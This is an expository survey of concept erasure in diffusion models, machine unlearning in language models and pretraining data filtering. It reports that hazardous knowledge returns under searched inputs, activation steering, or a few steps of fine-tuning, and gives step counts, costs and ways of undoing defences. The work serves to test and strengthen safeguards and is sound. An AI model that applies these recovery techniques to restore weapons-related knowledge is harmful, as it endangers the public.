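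REPO is a penalty in form, since the loss rises when the discriminator guesses correctly, but it penalizes the model for having readable information about toxicity, not just for producing toxic text. The result depends on the discriminator, much as LEACE's guarantee depends on the class of classifiers it covers. GPT-2 small's average toxicity score on outside prompts was 0.240 with a linear discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one. Training also doesn't prove that a different discriminator would fail.

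The researchers fine-tuned the treated models on ten toxic examples to test whether toxicity would return. The table shows toxicity scores on the outside prompts, including scores for circuit breakers, another method that works on representations.

| Method | GPT-2 medium, before | GPT-2 medium, after | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
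| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

The untreated models scored 0.513 and 0.486. On GPT-2, fine-tuning brought back 46 percent of the toxicity that DPO had removed and 29 percent of what REPO had removed. On Gemma, the figures were 25 and 15 percent. REPO therefore resisted fine-tuning better, but some toxicity returned after only ten examples. Working on representations wasn't enough by itself, because GPT-2 with circuit breakers ended up more toxic than the untreated model. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,000 harmless examples raised the toxicity score by only 0.001 with REPO and 0.013 with DPO.

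REPO had a larger advantage against automatically optimized prompts, which raised GPT-2's score to 0.660 with DPO but only to 0.208 with REPO. In another test, the researchers compared each treated model's internal activity with the original's and canceled the main difference while the model ran. This raised GPT-2's score with REPO from 0.206 to 0.308, a slightly larger increase than with DPO, which suggests that REPO had not removed everything the model needed to produce toxic text. The same test had almost no effect on Gemma with either method. Both models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

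### Erasing a concept from an image generator

The effect of erasure is more visible in text-to-image models, because anyone can see whether an erased object appears in the picture. Most research on erasure uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at each step until a picture remains. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. It can make this prediction with or without the user's prompt, and the difference between the two predictions shows how the prompt changes the picture.

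Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reverse this difference for the concept they want to erase. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes another copy until its prediction for the concept equals

ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)].

Here ε(x, t) is the frozen model's prediction for picture x at step t without a prompt, ε(x, c, t) is its prediction with a prompt naming the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one point in the picture, the frozen model predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the prompt "Van Gogh." With η = 1, the new model learns to predict 0.3 for "Van Gogh," which steers its pictures away from Van Gogh's style when somebody asks for it. The method needs no training pictures, because the frozen model supplies the training signal,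 and it takes 1,000 training steps.

One version, ESD-x, changes only the layers that use the prompt to guide the image. It works well for erasing an artist's style because it affects other styles very little. The other version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and works well for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Stable Diffusion, the model that ESD edits, originally came with a filter that blocked explicit images, but users could switch it off. ESD is harder to remove because it changes the model's weights. The paper's abstract claims that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights," but the main text says only that users can't easily circumvent it.

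Gandikota and colleagues describe the goal on the project's website as reducing the probability of images that fit the concept. This is closer to a penalty than to deletion, so the model may still contain information about what Van Gogh's paintings look like.

### Erased concepts under new inputs

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. The prompt might no longer guide the model toward the concept, even though the model can still generate it, or the model might have become unlikely to generate the concept at all. They tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, then used image classifiers to check whether the concept appeared.

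The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept. In the second column, a search program looked for an input that would bring the concept back. In the third, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the image. The last column shows how often the classifiers still recognized unrelated concepts when the model was prompted for them.

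| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when tested with ordinary prompts, but with an input found by search, the concept appeared in most images from three of them. UCE and ESD-x mainly change the layers that process the prompt, so a new input can get around the change. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept's images less likely, held up best but also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues see this as a trade-off between thorough erasure and preserving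 everything else.

The test that starts from a partly generated picture probably overstates how much of the concept the erased model retains, because the original model may already have drawn the object's outline. The comparison between methods is still informative, because the original model did the same part of the generation for all seven methods and the results still ranged from 3 to 62 percent.

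### Erased concepts after harmless fine-tuning

People who download an image model often fine-tune it on their own pictures, without intending to undo any erasure. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether such fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned it on other objects. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared when requested, in percent.

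| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

A little fine-tuning on unrelated pictures undid most or all of the erasure by ESD and EraseDiff. In a version of the test where MACE had erased ten celebrities, erased celebrities began to reappear after only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures. Sometimes an erased object appeared unprompted, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane.

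Erasing many concepts at once made the problem worse for ESD, so these figures may overstate it for a single concept. When the researchers erased only the character Iron Man, fine-tuning brought it back in 10 percent of ESD's images, 37 percent of EraseDiff's, and none of UCE's.

UCE was the most robust method in this experiment and the most vulnerable to inputs found by search in Lu and colleagues' tests. Both results fit how UCE works, which is by calculating a direct change to the layers that read the prompt, so that a celebrity's name leads to a generic person. Fine-tuning on pictures of other people does little to reconnect the name to the face, but the model can probably still generate the face from another input. A developer could reasonably claim that UCE's change survives harmless fine-tuning, but not that the model has lost the concept.

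Fine-tuning the model to recover the concept is a harder test. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that a small amount of this training brought back objects erased with either ESD or UCE, with high visual quality. Some of this could be new learning rather than recovery, and a control model like the one in the plot-twist experiment would help tell the two apart.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a simplified diffusion model whose network is a single matrix. They argue that fine-tuning partly restores the concept whenever the directions in which it changes the weights overlap with the directions that erasure cleared. Their formula gives a lower bound on this effect, proportional to the square root of the smallest overlap. The bound is zero if even one fine-tuning direction has no overlap, so the formula supports their claim less broadly than they suggest.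 They leave open whether the explanation extends to real, nonlinear networks.

Another question is who is responsible when a user's harmless fine-tuning restores a concept the developer had erased. The user may not know this can happen, so a developer who publishes a model with a concept erased should at least test whether ordinary fine-tuning restores it and report the results.

### Adding the missing activity back

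The tests with new inputs and fine-tuning do not show how much the erased model has changed internally. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined this for six erasure methods and 13 concepts. They recorded how the original model's internal activity differed between matching prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a dog in the same scene. From these differences, they picked a few dozen features that responded more weakly after erasure. They then added the original response back while the erased model generated new scenes, without changing its weights or the prompt.

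Erased objects and nudity often returned. Bicycles appeared in 81 to 100 percent of the test images with the five methods tested on bicycles, and nudity appeared in 48 to 77 percent. Cats appeared in 74 percent with ESD-x but only 10 percent with ESD-u. Adding random features instead had little effect in nearly every case.

Most art styles and copyrighted characters stayed erased, but Georges Seurat's style returned in 55 to 94 percent of images. Monet's style did not return with any of the six methods, although the detector had recognized it in only 47 percent of the original model's images.

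These rates are somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where in the network to add the activity, and they report whichever did better in the test. The detector also counted some images that contained only a texture or a part of the object. The added activity came from the original model, so it may have supplied some of the concept instead of revealing what the erased model still had. When a concept did not return, that shows only that the features and strengths they tried did not restore it.

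The audit requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can already use it to generate images of the concept. The audit is therefore more useful to developers checking their own work than to attackers. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are already public, which limits what erasure can achieve for that model.

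## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained language model

A developer who finds papers on dangerous viruses in a language model's training data could delete them and retrain the model from scratch, but this is often too expensive for a large model. Developers use unlearning to aim for the same result by changing the trained model. They supply a forget set of material the model should no longer know, such as those papers, and a retain set of material it should still know, such as Wikipedia articles.

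### The retrained model as the standard

An unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the forget set. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of made-up authors. When asked for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi, a model trained on all the authors answered "Hina Ameen." A model trained without her entry answered "Raza Ali," which is fluent but wrong. An unlearned model that produced gibberish would also not reveal the name, but anyone could tell it apart from the retrained model.

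A retrained model can still learn the forget set if someone trains it on that data, so the comparison must also cover relearning. An unlearned model meets the full standard only if teaching it the forget set takes as much data and training as teaching the retrained model.

Two models can give matching answers and still differ in how fast they relearn. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small language models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the English-only model in the same way.

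Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps. The model previously trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it, while the copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. The same thing happened when the material to be unlearned was multiplication and division.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without mentioning a retrained model. Take a fact nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

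I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights would have come out no differently, apart from chance, if the organization had been founded in the other year. A retrained model satisfies this as long as nothing else in its training data gives the answer away.

### RMU and circuit breaking

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) one of the most widely used unlearning methods. It scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u and a length c. Training then reduces

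average of ‖h(x) − cu‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set.

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for text x, h₀(x) is the original model's activation for the same text, and α is the weight given to the retain set.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the target cu is (6, 8). If a passage about growing a virus produces the activation (3, 4), its squared distance from the target is 25, and training pushes the activation toward (6, 8). All passages in the forget set share this target, so the later layers can no longer distinguish between them. A passage about football that produced (1, 2) before training adds nothing to the loss as long as it still produces (1, 2).

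Circuit breaking, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced to interrupt harmful answers, has no fixed target. It uses a similar term to hold ordinary activations in place, but on harmful text it reduces

max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))).

The cosine is 1 when the new activation points the same way as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. If the original was (3, 4), the loss reaches zero at both (4, −3) and (40, −30), because the cosine ignores length. In the paper's experiments, activations often became much longer. The researchers also tried RMU's loss in their setup, but training failed to converge.

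Neither loss trains the model to resemble a retrained one. A model that had never read the virus papers would process a sentence about viruses normally but would not know the details. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the model's activations for all the text that follows. McKinney and colleagues found that RMU's largest side effects were on texts that mentioned viruses, hacking or cybersecurity, where the model could produce gibberish. The model still has to recognize the subject to react this way.

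### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers can't publish test questions about how to build a weapon, so the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from the same 2024 paper as RMU, uses multiple-choice questions about related knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The benchmark also includes documents to use as forget sets.

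By this measure RMU works well. In McKinney and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the biology score from 64.3 to 30.4 percent and the cybersecurity score from 44.7 to 27.1 percent. The score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4 to 57.5 percent.

A score of 25 percent, however, shows only that the model doesn't pick the right answers when asked in the usual way. A model might also fail the questions and still help with a dangerous experiment, or pass them without being able to help with one. McKinney and colleagues call driving models toward random guessing a poor proxy for the quality of unlearning, and want benchmarks to measure side effects and resistance to limited fine-tuning instead.

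### Teaching some facts to recover others

To test whether unlearning had removed facts from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Testing it on the same facts used for fine-tuning would be a poor test of removal, because the fine-tuning may have taught the model the answers. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If training on the date of one event brings back the date of another, the second date must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

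They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four sets of facts, each with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Three of the sets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: dates from the 20th century, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. To unlearn each set, they used RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set), and training on wrong answers.

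After fine-tuning, the unlearned models scored at least 88 percent as high as the original model did after the same fine-tuning. Guessing explains only part of this. If the original scored 75 percent, a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent, a third as high, while a model that scored 88 percent as high would get 66 percent. Even when RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25 percent, fine-tuning still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

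The fourth set consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. The recovery rate for this set was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Facts a model learned in a late round of fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which are the ones developers usually worry about. Deeb and Roger tested only one such set and don't settle whether this holds in general.

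They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be there. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell to 35 percent after unlearning and returned to 83 percent after fine-tuning on the others.

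A model can still pass this test without having lost any knowledge. As Deeb and Roger point out, if each fact were hidden in its own part of the network, uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

### Undone in 16 steps

A few months later, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. The researchers attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, deleting weights and disturbing the activations. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

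The table shows scores for four of the methods, in percent except for the last column, which rates written answers out of 10. ELM trains the model to continue hazardous text in a harmless way, and TAR is designed to resist tampering.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
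| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning brought back nearly all of the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, while prompts raised the score by only two points. Someone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but this means little because it left the model barely able to write.

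Some of the attacks fine-tuned the model on the forget set, and Che and colleagues didn't compare the results with a model that had never seen the material. So these figures don't separate recovery from new learning as clearly as Deeb and Roger's do. But one training step on 64 excerpts from biology papers is very unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of different questions.

Testing a model with fine-tuning attacks is useful even to a company that never publishes its weights. In 64 of the 65 unlearned models that Che and colleagues examined, the better of two fine-tuning attacks raised the score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract.

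### Neurons that hide an answer

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the insides of unlearned models to find out why knowledge comes back. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. A positive product means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative product means that it makes the answer less likely.

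Unlearning can lower an answer's probability by weakening the neurons that support it or by strengthening neurons that oppose it. Suppose the supporting neurons contribute +5 and the opposing ones −1. Cutting the support to +1 brings the total to zero, and so does raising the opposition to −5, but in the second case the support remains, and someone who can disable the opposition can use it to recover the answer. Yang and colleagues found that most of the common methods they tested strengthened the opposition more than they weakened the support.

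Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever the influence of an opposing neuron changes. They unlearned facts about celebrities in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on others. Of those other facts, 48 percent returned with gradient difference alone and 15 percent with SSIUU. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions, the figures were 33 and 13 percent.

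These percentages cover only questions that the unlearned model was getting wrong, and random guessing would get about 33 percent of those right. The 68 percent that returned after plain gradient ascent is clear evidence of recovery, but most of the figures for ordinary instructions are no higher than chance. The influence scores are only local estimates, because they assume that the probability changes at a constant rate as the activation changes. The relearning results fit the account of hidden neurons but do not prove it.

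### Recovery through the form of a sentence

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that whether fine-tuning brings back forgotten material depends more on the form of the sentences than on their subject. They used TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and made a model unlearn ten of the authors. Then they tested whether it could still give those authors' full names.

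One group of models was trained further on other facts about the same ten people, such as where they were born. Another was trained on questions with the same wording as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in …?"), but about authors not targeted for unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first group recovered none of the ten people's names, even with many steps of further training, while the second recovered names within a few steps.

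This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a rise in a multiple-choice score. The names are invented, the model has to write each one out exactly, and none of them appear in the additional training data, so they can only have come from the weights.

Earlier research had suggested that recovery depends on the topic of the training data, but the number of training steps differed between datasets. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the effect of topic disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, training on "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text brought back about as much knowledge as training on descriptions of Harry.

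They suggest that a model trained to forget many questions with identical wording partly learns to block the wording. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced both the recovery and the damage to the rest of the model, and made forgetting faster. A developer can do this with any of the methods described so far. It protects against accidental recovery, but somebody who wants the material back can choose whatever training text recovers it best.

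### An update that can be applied again

McKinney and colleagues set out to make unlearning more precise, not more durable. Their method changes the weights by

ηG⁻¹g,

where g is the direction that makes the forget set less likely fastest, η is the step size, and G measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's output on the retain set. Suppose a model has two weights, the forget set calls for equal changes to both, and ordinary text is 100 times as sensitive to the first as to the second. Multiplying by G⁻¹ makes the change to the first weight 100 times smaller, so most of the unlearning happens where ordinary text will hardly notice it. A real model has billions of weights, so the researchers approximate G.

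On WMDP, their method suppressed hazardous answers about as well as RMU and ELM, and it changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions about 45 percent less than RMU did. On TOFU, a single step made the model's preferences between right and wrong answers statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained model's. But when asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in, the retrained model said horror, while the unlearned one repeated fragments of her name.

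None of the three methods made the unlearning last. The researchers fine-tuned the treated models on Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set, for 200 steps with eight texts per step. Nearly all of the biology score returned. Their own method best resisted fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles but did not withstand fine-tuning on the biology papers.

They then added the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned weights. If unlearning had lowered a weight by 0.03, they lowered it by another 0.03 from its fine-tuned value. This reduced the biology score again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set, and it worked considerably better with their update than with those from RMU or ELM.

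A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could therefore cheaply restore the unlearning after each job. Customers couldn't skip this step because they never hold the weights. The repair offers no protection when someone downloads an open-weight model, because that person can fine-tune it and leave the step out.

### Adding noise and training a copy

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, only the copy that had started from random weights relearned slowly. This suggests a way to make unlearning last. Developers could first suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method, then train a new network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. Because the new network starts from random weights, it learns the suppressed model's behavior and has no older knowledge left over.

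Training a new network from nothing is expensive, so their method, UNDO, only partly erases the old one. It replaces the suppressed model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, and α and β control the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains 6 percent of a random one. The damaged network then learns to imitate the suppressed model until it has regained at least 95 percent of that model's performance on the material to keep.

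Damaging the model more made the unlearning harder to reverse, but repairing the model then took more computing. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, and the process used 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed for retraining. The developer had to label only about 0.01 percent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas retraining would require sorting all of it.

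UNDO removed Korean and arithmetic well enough to pass the hardest test in this section. The attackers trained the model directly on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps. The researchers took the result from whichever learning rate recovered the most and compared it with a model that had never learned the material. But the models were tiny, and a whole language is much easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge than a branch of biology.

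The evidence on WMDP is weaker. The researchers applied a lighter version of UNDO (α = 0.25, with no random weights added) to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tried seven attacks on it. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but the model's MMLU score was almost 5 percent lower, and some other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. They had no retrained version of Gemma for comparison.

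Distillation also depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7 percent on multiplication and division. Another method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the material it should forget, left it with 80 percent and 1 percent. Distilling from the RMU model gave less durable results, presumably in part because the copy also learns any unwanted knowledge that remains in that model's outputs.

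### Projecting the knowledge away

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, insert a new operation after some of the model's layers. It multiplies the activation by

P = I − QᵀQ,

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged and the rows of Q are directions associated with the forget set. If Q has the single row (1, 0), P turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). It also turns (7, 4) into (0, 4), so no later layer can work out from the result what the first number was. To protect other knowledge, the researchers start with directions that the retain set doesn't use, and then train Q further.

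They designed the method for developers who receive repeated requests to remove knowledge from a model. When they used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget biology, its accuracy on biology questions fell from 64 to 36 percent, but unlearning chemistry and physics next brought it back up to 45 percent. With projection, accuracy stayed near chance as the model unlearned four subjects in a row.

Their relearning test was mild because the attacker, unlike those in most of the other studies, had no text on the forgotten topic. The model unlearned a topic called "Genes to traits," and the attacker then fine-tuned it on two neighboring topics, classification and heredity. After five passes through this material, accuracy on the forgotten topic was 38 percent with projection and around 50 percent with most other methods, compared with 35 percent for guessing.

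Wu and colleagues call projection irreversible, which is true of a single activation. But their method trains only about 100,000 new parameters, all in the inserted matrices, and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Anyone who holds the weights could presumably delete those matrices and recover the original model without any fine-tuning. The method therefore makes more sense for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

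### Unlearning in the less-used directions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute fast relearning to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in activations between texts, and many minor ones account for the rest. The researchers found that unlearning mainly shifts activations along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 percent of that shift but much less of the shift along the minor directions.

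They derive this from a simplified, linear model of training. The share of a change that relearning reverses is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Take a dominant direction with 100 times the variation of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 95 percent of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 3 percent along the minor one.

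Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the average activation and the few most dominant directions before it calculates the loss, so the loss acts mostly on the minor directions. They combined it with RMU, with a variant of circuit breaking, and with CIR, a technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP questions before and after Deeb and Roger's attack. The original Llama 3.1 model scored 64.0 in biology and 57.6 in cybersecurity.

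| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Circuit breaking with MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| Circuit breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Circuit breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

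In the last row, an attacker who fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the forgotten biology questions recovered almost none of its accuracy on the rest, and unlearning had lowered the model's MMLU score by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU barely helped on its own, but adding it to CIR lowered the biology score after the attack by another three points and the cybersecurity score by almost six.

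There is also reason to doubt that this test can show whether MCU removes knowledge or hides it. Xiao and colleagues describe the dominant directions as structure that many texts share and the minor ones as information specific to individual texts. A method that works in the minor directions may hide each fact separately, and Deeb and Roger warned that their test would miss this. A further test could train the model on the tested facts themselves and compare its learning speed with that of a model that had never learned them, which would help distinguish hiding from removal. The researchers also list weight compression and prompts designed to extract the knowledge as threats that still need testing.

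### Was the knowledge still there?

Researchers usually take fast relearning as a sign that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, because a few steps of fine-tuning can hardly teach a model what it first learned from a huge amount of text.

But related knowledge speeds up learning too. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian quickly even if they have never known it. Similarly, a model that knows ordinary virology well might need only a few papers to learn the hazardous part, even if it had never seen that part. Fast relearning would then not show whether unlearning had worked.

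Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model can distinguish between these explanations, because the retrained model has the same related knowledge but was never trained on the forget set. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60 percent accuracy after 20 steps of training. If the retrained model needs 25 steps to reach the same accuracy, related knowledge explains almost all of the speed. If it needs 400, the unlearned model must have kept some knowledge from the forget set.

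Lee and colleagues ran this comparison and found that related knowledge was not enough to explain the faster relearning. Their English-only model and the bilingual model trained to imitate it both knew English and gave nearly the same outputs, but the one that had once known Korean learned it much faster. In the plot-twist experiment by Jain and colleagues, the model that had never seen a twist was also slower to learn them at first.

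For isolated facts, a researcher doesn't need a retrained model, because general knowledge can't supply an invented author's name or a random birth year. Deeb and Roger confirmed this by taking a model that had never seen their invented people and fine-tuning it on some of the birth years. It reached at most 31 percent accuracy on the others, not far above guessing. So related knowledge can't explain the recovery of facts like these. It remains a serious alternative explanation for the recovery of skills, where learning one part helps with the next. The dangerous abilities that worry developers most are probably closer to skills than to isolated facts.

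Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because some methods make a model harder to fine-tune without removing anything. An attacker may get around these methods by trying different settings. Deeb and Roger did this with a model treated by RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations on harmful text. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as by fine-tuning the original model. If an unlearned model relearns more slowly than a retrained model under a few settings but much faster under the best one, the knowledge was still there.

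This comparison is difficult because producing the comparison model requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Researchers therefore use very small models, or facts they have added to a finished model by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that these added facts may be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training. A developer who does retrain a full-sized model can release that model and no longer needs the unlearned one.

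## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

If a developer deletes papers on dangerous viruses from the training data before pretraining, the model doesn't have to unlearn them later. Unlearning methods try to imitate a model retrained without the papers, and filtering produces such a model directly. If the filter catches everything, the model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to uncover. But a filter may miss some of the papers, and anyone who downloads the model can train it on them later. Filtering can therefore make the knowledge harder to acquire, but not impossible. Researchers usually measure the difficulty by how much fine-tuning the filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one.

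### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a mix with more specialized and instructional material. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them.
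2. A classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled documents, estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous biology. The program deletes documents that score above a threshold.

The keyword search takes very little computing and clears about 92 percent of the documents for training, so the classifier examines only the rest. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

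O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. For the first 500 billion tokens, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8.4 percent of the total. For the last 50 billion, they filtered one model's data with only the keyword search, removing 9.4 percent, and another's with both the keyword search and the classifier, removing 5 percent.

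A model can score 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, far above random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version that doesn't present the choices side by side and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. The researchers saw no loss of knowledge in unrelated subjects.

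### Teaching the removed material again

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the WMDP papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defenses, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text for just as long did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is better evidence than the slow relearning that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because ordinary text can teach a model almost nothing about viruses, though it can uncover knowledge that was hidden.

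The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attack costs about $50.

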